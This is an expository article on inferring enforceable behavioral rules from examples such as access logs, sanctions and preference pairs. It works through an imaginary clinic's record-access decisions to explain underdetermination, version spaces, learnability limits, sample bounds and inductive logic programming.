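# Inferring enforceable behavioral rules from examples when no written policy exists

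## What it means to infer a rule from examples

Inferring a rule from examples means working backwards from recorded decisions to a statement that would produce them. An example is one recorded case and its outcome, such as a request that a clerk refused, an action that an expert took, or a post that a moderator removed. A rule is an explicit statement that allows, requires or forbids an action under given conditions, or ranks one option above another. The problem arises wherever people decide cases with some consistency but nobody has written down how.

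In computer security, for example, *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026) describes organisations whose permissions have grown piecemeal over years, leaving the original policy document obsolete or incomplete. When such an organisation moves to a new access-control system, its logs may be the only reliable record of who may do what. *Automating Audit with Policy Inference* (Bichhawat, Fredrikson and Yang, 2021) considers a similar case, in which an auditor has no explicit policy but can judge whether a proposed fragment of one is at least partly correct. Its system infers fragments from audit log entries and adds those the auditor approves to a machine-readable policy, which then handles every later entry it applies to. In tests on synthetic medical records and the US health-privacy rule HIPAA, the inferred policy quickly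 converged on the full rule.

Sometimes a written policy leaves out its exceptions. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) describes a company that tells its staff to empathise with an upset customer before discussing a solution. One customer, who wanted a concrete refund amount, grew angrier with each expression of sympathy. The instruction is written down, but the exception exists only as an anecdote. Other norms have never been put into words. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) uses the example of the distance people keep in conversation. People learn this norm from cases, may not notice that it guides them, and may give flimsy reasons for what they did if nobody is likely to challenge them. Studying people's decisions is therefore a better way to infer their rule than asking them to state it.

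A person without a written policy usually wants an enforceable rule, one whose conditions anyone can check from the available facts and that gives the same verdict no matter who applies it. Matching past decisions is only part of this, since someone must also decide that the rule deserves enforcement.

### A clinic without a written policy

In a small imaginary clinic, staff ask to see patients' records, and a supervisor allows or refuses each request. The supervisor knows four facts about each request: the staff member's role, whether they are assigned to the patient, the time of day, and whether there is an emergency.

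| Case | Role | Assigned to the patient | Time | Emergency | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nurse | Yes | Day | No | Allowed |
| 2 | Nurse | Yes | Night | No | Allowed |
| 3 | Doctor | Yes | Day | No | Allowed |
| 4 | Doctor | No | Night | Yes | Allowed |
| 5 | Nurse | No | Day | No | Refused |
| 6 | Clerk | No | Day | No | Refused |
| 7 | Clerk | No | Night | No | Refused |
| 8 | Doctor | No | Day | No | Refused |

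More than one rule reproduces all eight decisions. One such rule allows a request if the person is assigned to the patient, or if the person is a doctor and there is an emergency, and refuses all other requests.

Case 4 has a real counterpart. Most electronic record systems include an emergency override, which hospitals call "break-the-glass", that lets staff authorise their own access. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 staff members, about 45% of the users, opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records using the override. Access meant as an exception can make up a large part of the data from which someone later tries to infer the rule.

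### What each kind of example leaves out

The clinic's table holds labelled decisions, which are the most convenient examples to learn from because they include both refusals and approvals and list the facts of each case with its outcome. But the table doesn't give reasons. The supervisor may have refused the clerk in case 6 for being a clerk, for being unassigned, or for both. Relevant facts may also be missing. If the doctor in case 8 was refused because the patient had asked for privacy, no rule built from these four columns can express that. The table also covers only the requests that people happened to make, so it includes no assigned clerk and no nurse in an emergency.

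A demonstration is an action that a competent person took, such as a nurse working through a week's worth of records. It shows which records the nurse opened, but not whether the nurse skipped the others because a rule forbade opening them or because they were not useful. Telling which reason applies requires some idea of what the nurse would have done without a rule.

Anyone who looks for norms in observed conduct faces the same difficulty. A norm is a rule that a community upholds, usually by punishing violations. Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020), in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, searched for norms in 513,906 sequences of events between pairs of governments, extracted from a database of news reports. Earlier work could assume that the observer knew the agents' plans, but observers don't know governments' plans. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical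 model of which events tend to follow which, then tested whether a candidate norm explained the sequences better than the model did alone. The model is an imperfect baseline for behavior without norms, because they fitted it to conduct that any existing norms had already shaped.

Sanctions are visible negative responses to an action: a penalty, a rebuke, the removal of a post. Unlike conduct alone, they signal that a particular action was wrong, but the people who impose them rarely state the rule. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, note that people mostly punish through silence, avoidance or exclusion, and that online communities often remove a post without explaining why. Their experiment reproduces this among AI agents that debate exam questions. The established agents share a hidden norm, such as writing the made-up word "brimble" instead of "because", and a newcomer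 that breaks it receives only the reply "No response." The newcomer then has evidence that something in its message was wrong, but not of what it was. The absence of a sanction is even harder to interpret, because the community may have permitted the action or may have missed it.

An access log lists who performed which operation on which resource, and when. If the clinic kept only a log of opened records, cases 5 to 8 would disappear. Xu and Stoller (2014) note in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* that a log gives only a lower bound on what people may do, because nobody uses every permission they hold. A rule that allowed only what the log contains would lock out a nurse who was on leave during the period it covers. Any sensible method therefore has to accept some over-assignments, which are permissions that the inferred rule grants but no example shows anyone granting.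 A log can also suggest that people may do more than they should, because an entry may record the use of a permission that the person should never have had.

Preference pairs come from the training and testing of language models. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard form as a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks the better one. The label omits the reason for the choice. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the considerations behind a choice depend on context, interact and sometimes conflict, so there may be no single stable rule behind the labels. The label is also only comparative. An annotator who picks the better of two bad answers produces the same label as one who picks the better of two good ones, so pairs can support a rule about what to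 prefer but do not by themselves show that anything is forbidden.

### The parts of a rule

Social scientists who study institutions have a standard way of breaking rules into parts, called the Institutional Grammar. *IG Parser* (Frantz, 2025), which describes software for doing this, gives the example of a rule that an officer who observes or hears of a violation must fine the violator and report them to an authority. The officer is the actor and the violator is the object. "Must" is the deontic, the word that makes the action compulsory, forbidden or optional. Fining and reporting are the actions, and observing or hearing of a violation is the condition under which the rule applies. A rule may also have an "or else", which states the penalty for breaking it. Because the example rule has two conditions and two actions, the notation can split it into several simpler statements that someone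 can check separately.

Under the *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020), a rule with no stated condition applies "under all conditions". An inferred rule that omits a condition is therefore broader than the original, and a reader who takes it for a rough summary will apply it too widely.

Deontic rules take three forms: obligation, prohibition and permission. Logicians long defined permission as the absence of a contrary obligation (P*a* ≡ ¬O¬*a*), so that an action is permitted exactly when there is no duty to refrain from it. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) finds this unsatisfactory and distinguishes weak permission, where nothing in the code forbids the action, from strong permission, where the code expressly allows it. A record of decisions does not show which kind applied. When the clinic's supervisor let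 the nurse in case 1 through, there may have been an understanding that assigned nurses have access, or the supervisor may just have seen no reason to object. If the clinic later prohibits such access, a strong permission can stand as an exception, but a weak permission ends.

Exceptions are usually permissions that override a general prohibition. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a ban on private cars on weekends when air pollution is high, with an exception for emergencies. They also show that it is easy to encode an exception incorrectly. Suppose a norm forbids U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign permits them, and someone encodes the exception as an obligation that outranks the ban. This lifts the ban, but it also requires every driver who meets the sign to make a U-turn. The clinic's emergency clause should permit a doctor to open the record without requiring the doctor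 to do so.

The last part is the default, the verdict for cases that no rule mentions. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) point out in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* that most methods that infer access rules produce a list of permissions on top of a default refusal, so the system refuses an unmatched request rather than leaving it undecided. A code built on weak permission instead allows whatever no rule forbids. If an unassigned nurse asks for a record in an emergency, and no rule covers the case, the first kind of system refuses the request and the second grants it. Whoever designed the system usually chose the default before looking at any examples.

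### Rules and predictors

A program can also reproduce decisions without containing any rule that a person could read. A classifier, for example, learns from labelled cases to predict the label of a new one. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) uses a toy problem to compare learning of this kind with learning a readable rule. Four people report their job, whether they enjoy lego and whether they are happy. A neural network would learn a table of numbers that weight these features, while a logic-based learner would return the rule that anyone who builds lego for a living and enjoys lego is happy. Both might predict equally well, but a reader can object to the rule at once, for instance because only one of the four people was happy, whereas the table of numbers contains no readable claim to dispute.

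Reward models are the counterpart for preference pairs. Developers train a neural network to score responses so that the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher score, then use the scores to train a language model. The score doesn't show why one response is better than another. Findeis and colleagues consider this a practical problem because annotators have unintended habits, such as sometimes favouring an assertive answer over a true one. A reward model trained on their labels can learn such a habit, and there is no written rule in which someone could spot it.

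A language-model judge is a language model prompted to compare two responses and choose the better one. The prompt may simply ask for the better response, or it may include a constitution, which is a list of principles, written in ordinary language, for choosing between responses. A judge with a constitution falls somewhere between a rule and a predictor, because people can read its criteria but can't see how it weighs them against each other. Clifford and colleagues observe that different models can reach different judgments from the same criteria.

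Findeis and colleagues concede that a predictor such as a reward model may be the better choice where accuracy matters most, since a few short principles cannot capture everything that went into thousands of judgments. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati describe the same weakness in access rules, repeating an earlier finding that no existing method recovers a completely accurate policy from logs. They examine systems that apply inferred rules to the requests those rules cover and use a classifier for the rest.

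An explicit rule can still be hard to read. Kumar and colleagues built their system, LANTERN, because these methods usually output formal expressions that a department chair or a dean cannot follow. LANTERN uses a language model to translate these expressions into plain prose, so that managers can compare the rules with what they intended. Even a clear rule may not be the one that the decision-makers used. Findeis and colleagues warn that although their principles correlate with annotators' choices, the data do not prove that the annotators followed them.

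### A short history

Logic-based learning is the oldest of the approaches. Ryszard Michalski had an algorithm for inducing rules from cases by 1969, and Gordon Plotkin worked out much of the theory of generalisation soon after. Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns logical rules from positive and negative examples together with background knowledge. Cropper and Dumančić date the field to a 1991 paper by Stephen Muggleton. In an early application to drug design in 1992, Ross King and colleagues gave an ILP system pairs of drugs labelled by which was more active, data that look much like today's preference pairs. The system produced readable rules about the chemical features that made the difference.

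Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which many separate programs interact, asked instead how a newcomer could work out a society's norms by watching it. They tried ILP, reinforcement learning and Bayesian inference, among other techniques, mostly on simulated societies with litterers in parks and diners in restaurants. Murali and colleagues turned to international news because so little of this work had studied real conduct.

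In computer security, researchers first worked on inferring roles. Organisations that granted permissions by job role wanted to recover sensible roles from the permissions people already had, and by 2014 role mining was a small commercial market of about $70 million. Xu and Stoller then presented what they believed was the first algorithm to infer rules from logs based on attributes, such as a person's department or a document's project. They noticed that the task was close to ILP and, for comparison, translated it for Progol, an established ILP system. Others have since added rules that deny access and methods for sparse logs.

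Constitution extraction dates from 2024, when Findeis and colleagues and several other groups independently began to turn preference data into written principles. The name *Inverse Constitutional AI* refers to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which developers write the principles first and a language model uses them to give feedback on responses. Findeis and colleagues credit older rule-learning methods, which also generated candidate rules and measured each against the data, but they wrote their candidates in ordinary language. Non-experts can read and edit such rules, but the wording is more ambiguous than logic, and applying the rules requires a language model.

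## Why examples alone do not fix the rule

The rule that admits assigned staff, and doctors in an emergency, is not the only one that fits the clinic's eight decisions. The clinic could instead allow a request if the person is assigned to the patient or there is any emergency. Or it could allow it if the person is assigned, or is a doctor working at night. All three rules reproduce the table, yet they disagree about requests that nobody has made. Since all of them let assigned staff through, only requests from unassigned staff can separate them:

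| New request from an unassigned person | Assigned, or any emergency | Assigned, or a doctor at night | Assigned, or a doctor in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, day, emergency | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Doctor, night, no emergency | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Doctor, day, emergency | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

If a clinic wrongly inferred the rule that doctors may open records at night, it would let every doctor open every record until morning and deny those same doctors access in a daytime emergency.

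These three rules are a tiny fraction of those that fit the table. Its columns distinguish 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 types of request. A complete policy either allows or refuses each type, so there are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible policies. The eight cases are all of different types, so they settle eight verdicts and leave sixteen open, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 policies still fit. Another thousand daytime requests from assigned nurses would not rule out any of them. For any type of request missing from the table, exactly half of the remaining policies allow it and half refuse it. Any opinion about the unassigned nurse in an emergency must therefore come from something other than the eight decisions.

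Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence fits more than one hypothesis. This problem affects every kind of example, including preference pairs, where different constitutions can explain the same dataset about equally well.

### Grue and quus

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman coined the word "grue" for the best-known version of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains that a thing is grue if it is examined before some future time *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. These observations equally support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but an emerald first examined after *t* would be green under the first statement and blue under the second. In the clinic, a rule that admits assigned staff until the end of the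 year and unassigned staff from then on would fit the supervisor's decisions as well as a rule that always admits only assigned staff.

Rudolf Carnap replied that a sound method should exclude words like "grue", whose definitions refer to a particular time. But which words need a time in their definitions depends on the language one starts from. Suppose a language has "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" (blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green) as its basic words. A speaker of that language would have to define "green" by reference to a time, as grue if examined before *t*, otherwise bleen. Goodman's own answer was that people prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning they have used it in many more past predictions.

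Entrenchment describes how people choose their words, but it doesn't guarantee that they choose well. Real policies sometimes change on a fixed date, such as when a new privacy law takes effect, and then the rule with a date in it is correct. A program that infers access rules rarely produces anything like "grue" because its data has no column for such a property. Whoever chose the columns had already decided which similarities between cases the program could use.

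Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein raises a more radical doubt, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out as follows. A person who has never added numbers above 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person had always meant "quus", an operation that matches addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All the person's past sums fit both operations, but if they meant quus, the right answer is 5. The sceptic grants the person perfect memory and full access to their own mind, and asks whether even then any fact makes it true that they were following one rule and not the other.

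An instruction learned at school doesn't help, because someone could interpret it in a quus-like way too. The simplicity of addition doesn't help either. Simplicity can guide a choice between two hypotheses about what the person meant, but the sceptic denies that any fact makes either hypothesis true.

The most discussed reply is that the rule consists in the person's dispositions, meaning how they would answer if asked. This reply faces three difficulties. People have dispositions about only finitely many sums. Some people are disposed to make systematic mistakes, and on this view their mistakes would be correct applications of some unusual rule. And how a person would answer is different from how they ought to answer. Other philosophers treat following a rule as a basic fact that needs no explanation in other terms. Kripke proposes, on Wittgenstein's behalf, giving up the search for a fact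 that determines which rule someone follows. Instead, people count someone as adding when that person's answers agree with the community's often enough, especially in simple cases. Critics object that this presupposes facts about what complies with a rule. Philosophers also dispute whose argument this is. Kripke presented it without endorsing it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*. Another encyclopedia entry, *Rule Following*, reports Baker and Hacker's objection that Wittgenstein never meant to produce a paradox.

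A clinic can run without settling that dispute, but it faces the same difficulty about mistakes. If the clinic's rule is by definition whatever the supervisor would decide, then even decisions based on a habitual misreading of the night rota count as correct, and a method that reproduces every decision will write the misreading into the policy. The supervisor may also never have formed a view about clerks in emergencies, in which case there is no existing rule on that point to recover.

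### Version spaces

Computer scientists make the problem manageable by limiting which rules a method may consider. The hypothesis language is the set of rules that the method can express and therefore find. The textbook chapter *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* defines the version space as the rules in that set that are consistent with the examples. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) introduced a procedure that finds all the consistent rules and, after each new example, removes those that conflict with it. Mitchell discussed it in the context of Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

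The choice of language can easily be too strict. Suppose the clinic considers only rules that list conditions joined by "and", such as "a nurse, by day". The four allowed cases share no value in any column, so the only such rule that covers them all has no conditions. That rule allows everything, including cases 5 to 8, which it should deny, so the version space is empty.

Suppose instead that every rule has the form "allow if assigned, or if" followed by a list of conditions on role, time and emergency. A list can name one of three roles or leave the role open, and it can name either value of time and of emergency or leave them open, which makes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 rules. Five of them fit all eight cases. They allow assigned staff and, in addition, one of the following:

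- anyone in an emergency
- a doctor at night
- a doctor in an emergency
- anyone in an emergency at night
- a doctor in an emergency at night

Instead of the whole list, a program can store only the most general rules (anyone in an emergency; a doctor at night) and the most specific one (a doctor in an emergency at night), because every rule between them also fits. If the supervisor now refused an unassigned nurse in a daytime emergency, "anyone in an emergency" would no longer fit. Two narrower rules, "a doctor in an emergency" and "anyone in an emergency at night", would replace it among the most general.

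The drop from 65,536 candidates to five comes from restricting the language, since the eight decisions are the same as before. No assigned clerk appears in the table, for instance, but all five rules allow one because whoever set up the language wrote "allow if assigned" into every rule. Systems for inductive logic programming, which search much richer languages, also depend on restrictions. Cropper and Dumančić call such a restriction a language bias, and describe choosing a good one as both necessary for efficient learning and a major challenge.

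### Learning without refusals

A log of opened records would omit the refusals in cases 5 to 8. Without those refusals, eight of the 36 rules would fit instead of five. The three extra rules would admit any doctor, anyone at night, and everyone, respectively. More log entries could never eliminate the rule that admits everyone, because every opened record is consistent with it.

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved a general result about this situation while studying how a learner could work out a language from its sentences alone. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) lays out the argument in simple steps. The learner receives an endless sequence of examples from the target set, in any order, with every member appearing at least once. After each example the learner guesses what the set is, and nobody tells it whether the guess is correct. It succeeds if it eventually reaches the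 right answer and never changes it.

Suppose a hospital may limit how many times a month a doctor can use the emergency override. The limit could be any number, or there could be no limit, and the log shows only how often doctors actually used the override. Any learner that infers the policy from this log will fail on at least one of the possible policies. To see why, imagine an opponent who chooses what the log contains. The opponent supplies months with one use until the learner guesses that the limit is one, then adds months with two uses until the learner guesses two, and so on. If the learner keeps revising its guess forever, the log is a valid record of a hospital with no limit, but the learner never settles on that answer. If the learner stops revising, the opponent stops raising the number of uses, and the learner is left with a wrong guess about a hospital that does have a limit.

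The theorem applies to any collection that contains an endless chain of ever larger sets and the union of those sets. Johnson shows that writers on cognitive science have often misread it. The difficulty comes from how the candidates are nested inside one another, not from the complexity of any single rule. A learner that always guesses one particular rule trivially "learns" that rule, however complex it is. The proof covers every learner, including those with biases, so a clever bias or a better memory does not help.

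The theorem does not apply to the clinic's table, which allows only finitely many policies. *Language Generation* (2025) notes that positive examples are always enough to identify a member of a finite family in the limit. A learner that permits only the types of request it has already seen will eventually be right, but it cannot detect when that has happened, and until then it refuses requests that the supervisor would allow. Treating everything absent from the log as forbidden amounts to a closed-world assumption, which suits a complete staff list better than an access log. Cropper and Dumančić explain that inductive logic programming usually makes this assumption about background facts, so that anything not stated to be true counts as false.

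A recorded refusal can rule out rules that are too permissive. In the override example, a single refusal of an eighth use rules out every limit above seven, as well as "no limit". Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove that negative examples make a similar difference when a detector must learn to tell whether a language model's outputs all lie within the set of correct statements. From correct statements alone, this is exactly as hard as Gold's problem, and so impossible for most collections of candidate sets. With labelled incorrect statements as well, it is possible for every countable collection, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

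Producing new acceptable examples is much easier than finding the boundary. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit with Noise* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that a learner can produce new valid examples from positive examples alone, for any target set in a countable collection. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that the learner can stay inside a safe part of the target set and never needs to know where the set ends. A newcomer who only wants to stay out of trouble can often do the same, but a gatekeeper can't, because other people choose the requests and some will fall near the boundary.

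*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) proposes a less strict standard of success, which lets the learner give a short list of candidate rules. In the override example, two candidates are enough: a limit equal to the highest number of uses seen so far, and no limit. One of them will eventually be right and stay right. The hospital still can't enforce a list of two rules, but it now knows to ask whether there is a limit.

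### How many examples are enough

Gold's learner has unlimited time and must find exactly the right rule. A different branch of learning theory asks for less: a rule that is probably almost right after a limited number of labelled cases. Kanade (2017), in *Consistent Learners, Occam's Razor*, gives the standard result for a finite set of candidate rules. Let |H| be the number of candidates, ε the share of future cases that the chosen rule may get wrong, and δ the acceptable risk that the procedure fails. A rule that fits all the examples is then good enough, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples *m* satisfies

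m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

A bad rule is one that errs on at least a share ε of cases, so it fits a random case with probability at most 1 − ε. It fits *m* independent cases with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one fits all *m* cases is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ gives the bound.

With ε = δ = 0.05, the bound for 1,000 candidate rules is 20 × (6.91 + 3.00), or 199 examples after rounding up. For all 2²⁴ clinic policies it is 393. Multiplying the number of candidates by almost 17,000 only about doubles the examples needed, because the bound depends on the logarithm. Even the small language of 36 rules needs 132 examples, so the bound guarantees almost nothing with eight cases.

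The guarantee holds only if someone fixes the set of candidates before looking at the data, one of the candidates matches the true decisions without error, and the examples are independent draws from the same stream that future requests will come from. These conditions are hard to meet in real clinics. One nurse asks for the same patient's record twenty times in a week, supervisors contradict each other, and staff stop making requests they expect to be refused.

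When no candidate rule fits perfectly, a weaker guarantee still holds. With enough examples, the chosen rule will probably do almost as well as the best rule in the set, though even the best may be poor (Sterkenburg, 2023, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*). The number of examples needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, which at ε = 0.05 means a factor of 400 instead of 20. Sterkenburg also warns that such guarantees describe how reliable a procedure is before anyone draws the examples. Strictly, they do not give the probability that the particular rule it produced is good.

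The bigger problem for enforcement is that ε counts errors by how often they occur. If emergencies make up 2% of requests, a rule that gets every emergency wrong can still meet the 5% standard. A random sample of 199 requests would contain about four emergencies, perhaps none of them involving an unassigned nurse.

### What a preference for short rules buys

Choosing among the rules that fit the examples requires some preference, usually for shorter rules. Kanade motivates this preference with a program that memorises its data. The equivalent rule for the clinic would allow only requests identical to cases 1, 2, 3 and 4. It reproduces every decision in the table, but it would refuse an assigned doctor at night, and it is as long as the table it is supposed to explain.

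Considering only short rules also gives better guarantees, because there are few of them. A notation with two symbols has fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ expressions of length *n* or less, and the bound requires fewer examples when there are fewer candidates. The benefit comes from committing in advance to a small set. Sterkenburg quotes a 1978 observation by Judea Pearl that any other set of the same size would do equally well, even one made up entirely of long and ugly rules. No theorem here shows that the shorter of two rules that fit the examples is more likely to be the one the supervisor follows.

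A rule's length also depends on the vocabulary used to write it, as "grue" suggests. "Assigned, or any emergency" has two conditions, while "assigned, or a doctor at night" has three. If the clinic's software marked every doctor on a night shift as "on call", the second rule could be written as "assigned, or on call", and it would also have two conditions.

With the current columns, "assigned, or any emergency" is the shortest of the five rules in the version space and allows 18 of the 24 types of request. The longest, which admits an unassigned person only if they are a doctor in an emergency at night, allows 13. The shortest rule's five extra permissions are over-assignments, and two of them would let an unassigned clerk open a record in any emergency. Someone worried about privacy would therefore choose the longest rule, while someone worried about a patient whose nurse can't see an allergy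 warning might well choose the shortest. Which mistake is worse can't be determined from the eight decisions or from the number of conditions in each rule.

### Asking about a separating case

It often takes less effort to ask the supervisor about a separating case, which is a request, real or imagined, on which the surviving rules disagree. One answer can eliminate more rules than a long run of ordinary records. For the five rules in the version space, two or three questions are enough. The first two are whether the supervisor would let an unassigned doctor open a record in a daytime emergency, and whether they would let an unassigned nurse do so in an emergency at night. If both may, only "anyone in an emergency" survives. If only the doctor may, the rule is "a doctor in an emergency", and if only the nurse may, it is "anyone in an emergency at night". If neither may, two rules remain,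 and a third question, about an unassigned doctor on a quiet night, decides between them.

The clinic could instead wait for these cases to arise, but if an unassigned doctor faces a daytime emergency in one of every 500 requests, the wait will average about 500 requests. The advantage of asking over waiting grows with the number of candidate rules. When each question splits the remaining rules in half, ten questions are enough to find one rule among 1,000, whereas the sample bound required 199 random cases to find one that is probably 95% accurate. Questions cannot always split the rules this evenly. With no restriction on the language, each answer settles only one type of request, so the clinic would have to ask about all sixteen missing types.

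Answers to imagined cases can also be unreliable. A supervisor who says in a meeting that nurses must wait for a doctor may not hold to that when a patient is in distress. When the supervisor has never thought about a case, their answer is a new decision about what the clinic's policy should be, and the clinic should record it as one.

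## Learning logical rules from labelled cases

Inductive logic programming (ILP) can take the clinic's table almost as it stands. It needs three inputs. The background knowledge *B* contains the facts of each case and anything else already known about the domain. The positive examples *E*⁺ are conclusions that the learned rules must imply, here that the clinic allows requests 1 to 4. The negative examples *E*⁻ are conclusions that the rules must not imply, here that it allows requests 5 to 8. From these an ILP system searches for a hypothesis *H*, a set of rules that meets two requirements, which Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026), in *ALBI*, state as follows:

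- Completeness: *B* ∪ *H* ⊨ *e* for every *e* in *E*⁺
- Consistency: *B* ∪ *H* ⊭ *e* for every *e* in *E*⁻

The sign ⊨ means "logically implies". Together, the facts and rules must imply every approval the supervisor gave, and must not imply approval of any request the supervisor refused.

An ILP system writes facts and rules in the same notation. The facts of case 4 look like this:

```
role(r4, doctor).   time(r4, night).   emergency(r4).
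```

The words `role`, `time` and `emergency` are predicates, which name a property of a thing or a relation between things. No fact states that the doctor in request `r4` is assigned to the patient, so the closed-world assumption makes that false. A single rule, or clause, looks like this:

```
allow(R) :- assigned(R).
```

The sign `:-` means "if". The conclusion on its left is the head of the clause, and the conditions on its right are the body. The capital `R` is a variable that stands for any request. Commas in a body mean "and". Several clauses with the same head work as "or", because any one of them is enough to reach the conclusion.

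A simpler learner could also handle the clinic's table, since every case has the same four columns. But "assigned" is a column only because somebody had already looked up whether this nurse cares for this patient. ILP can start from the rota itself and learn a clause that connects three things, the request, the staff member and the patient:

```
allow(R) :- requester(R, S), record_of(R, P), assigned(S, P).
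```

### Declaring what a rule may contain

The designer of an ILP task sets the hypothesis language with mode declarations, which are templates for heads and bodies. In the notation that Corapi, Russo and colleagues (2011), in *Normative Design using Inductive Learning*, use, `modeh` introduces a template for a head and `modeb` a template for a condition. The clinic might declare:

```
modeh(allow(+request)).
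modeb(assigned(+request)).
modeb(role(+request, #role)).
modeb(time(+request, #time)).
modeb(emergency(+request)).
```

The sign `#` marks a particular value, such as `doctor`. The sign `-` marks an output, a variable that a condition can introduce. The sign `+` marks an input, a variable that must already occur in the head or be an output of an earlier condition. In the rota clause, `requester` outputs `S` and `record_of` outputs `P`. Because `assigned` takes both as inputs, a learner can't write `assigned(S, P)` until earlier conditions have introduced the two people.

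The clinic's five declarations permit 48 rule bodies, if each body mentions at most one role and one time of day. None of these bodies can contain "not assigned", however many cases the clinic adds. Corapi and colleagues leave the choice of declarations to the designer, and warn that the search takes longer with many declarations but may find only part of the answer with few.

### From cases to clauses

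One clause is more general than another if it covers every case the other covers. A learner generalises a clause by dropping a condition, or by replacing a name such as `r4` with a variable. It specialises a clause by doing the reverse. Adding a whole clause makes the program more general, since requests can then qualify in one more way.

A top-down search starts with a clause that is too general and adds conditions. On the clinic's eight cases it begins with `allow(R).`, which has no conditions and so allows every case. The best single condition to add is `assigned(R)`, which covers cases 1, 2 and 3 and no refusals. The learner keeps this clause, sets those three cases aside and starts again for case 4. The condition `emergency(R)` covers case 4 and no refusals, so the search stops at "assigned, or any emergency", the shortest of the rival rules that fit the table.

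Suppose the clinic then puts two separating cases to the supervisor. The supervisor would allow an unassigned doctor to open a record in a daytime emergency (case 9) but would refuse an unassigned nurse in an emergency at night (case 10). With ten cases, each possible first condition covers the following numbers of allowed and refused requests:

| Condition | First round: allowed / refused | Second round: allowed / refused |
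|---|---|---|
| None | 5 / 5 | 2 / 5 |
| Assigned | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Nurse | 2 / 2 | 0 / 2 |
| Doctor | 3 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
| Clerk | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |
| Day | 3 / 3 | 1 / 3 |
| Night | 2 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Emergency | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 |

The first round again produces the clause for assigned staff. In the second round, which has only cases 4 and 9 left to explain, no single condition covers an allowed request without also letting in a refused one. "Emergency" comes close, but it admits the nurse from case 10. The learner therefore adds another condition to it. "Night" would keep the nurse and lose case 9. "Day" would exclude the nurse but lose case 4. "Doctor" excludes the nurse and keeps both allowed cases. (Starting from "doctor" and adding "emergency" leads to the same clause.) The finished program is:

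```
allow(R) :- assigned(R).
allow(R) :- role(R, doctor), emergency(R).
```

Anyone can check the rule by hand. Cases 1 to 3 satisfy the first clause, cases 4 and 9 satisfy the second, and the five refused requests satisfy neither.

A bottom-up search works in the opposite direction, generalising from full descriptions of single cases. Cases 4 and 9 share a doctor and an emergency but differ in the time of day, so their common generalisation drops the time. Cases 1, 2 and 3 share only the assignment. Cases 1 and 4 have nothing in common, so merging them would produce a clause without conditions, which would admit every refused request. The merges the learner keeps give the same two clauses.

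Newer systems use a general-purpose solver for the search. *Symmetry breaking for inductive logic programming* (2025) describes how one of them, Popper, tests hypotheses on the examples in order of size and stores those that cover at least one positive and no negatives. It then looks for the smallest combination of stored hypotheses that covers all the positives. Each test also rules out other hypotheses. A clause that admits all nurses would admit case 5, a negative example, so Popper can skip every more general clause. A clause that admits all clerks covers no allowed request, so Popper can skip more specific clauses such as "clerks at night". Popper can therefore find a smallest program without testing every program, but only among programs in the language that the designer declared.

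### Exceptions and defaults

The clinic may want to let patients seal their records against everyone, including assigned staff. Logic programs express such an exception with negation as failure, in which `not p` holds whenever the program cannot derive `p`:

```
allow(R) :- assigned(R), not sealed(R).
```

If a patient seals a record, the new fact `sealed(r1)` removes an approval that the program previously derived. In ordinary logic an additional premise never removes a conclusion. Logics in which it can are called non-monotonic, and Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, argue that ethical rules need one because they are defaults that tolerate exceptions. The same device can express the clinic's default refusal:

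```
refuse(R) :- request(R), not allow(R).
```

Negation as failure treats a missing fact as a false one. If a patient hands in the form on Friday and nobody enters it until Monday, `not sealed(R)` holds all weekend and the record stays open. A clinic that required `consented(R)` instead would keep the record closed until someone entered the consent. The two rules give the same result when the files are complete, but when an entry is missing, the first can wrongly leave a record open and the second can wrongly keep one closed.

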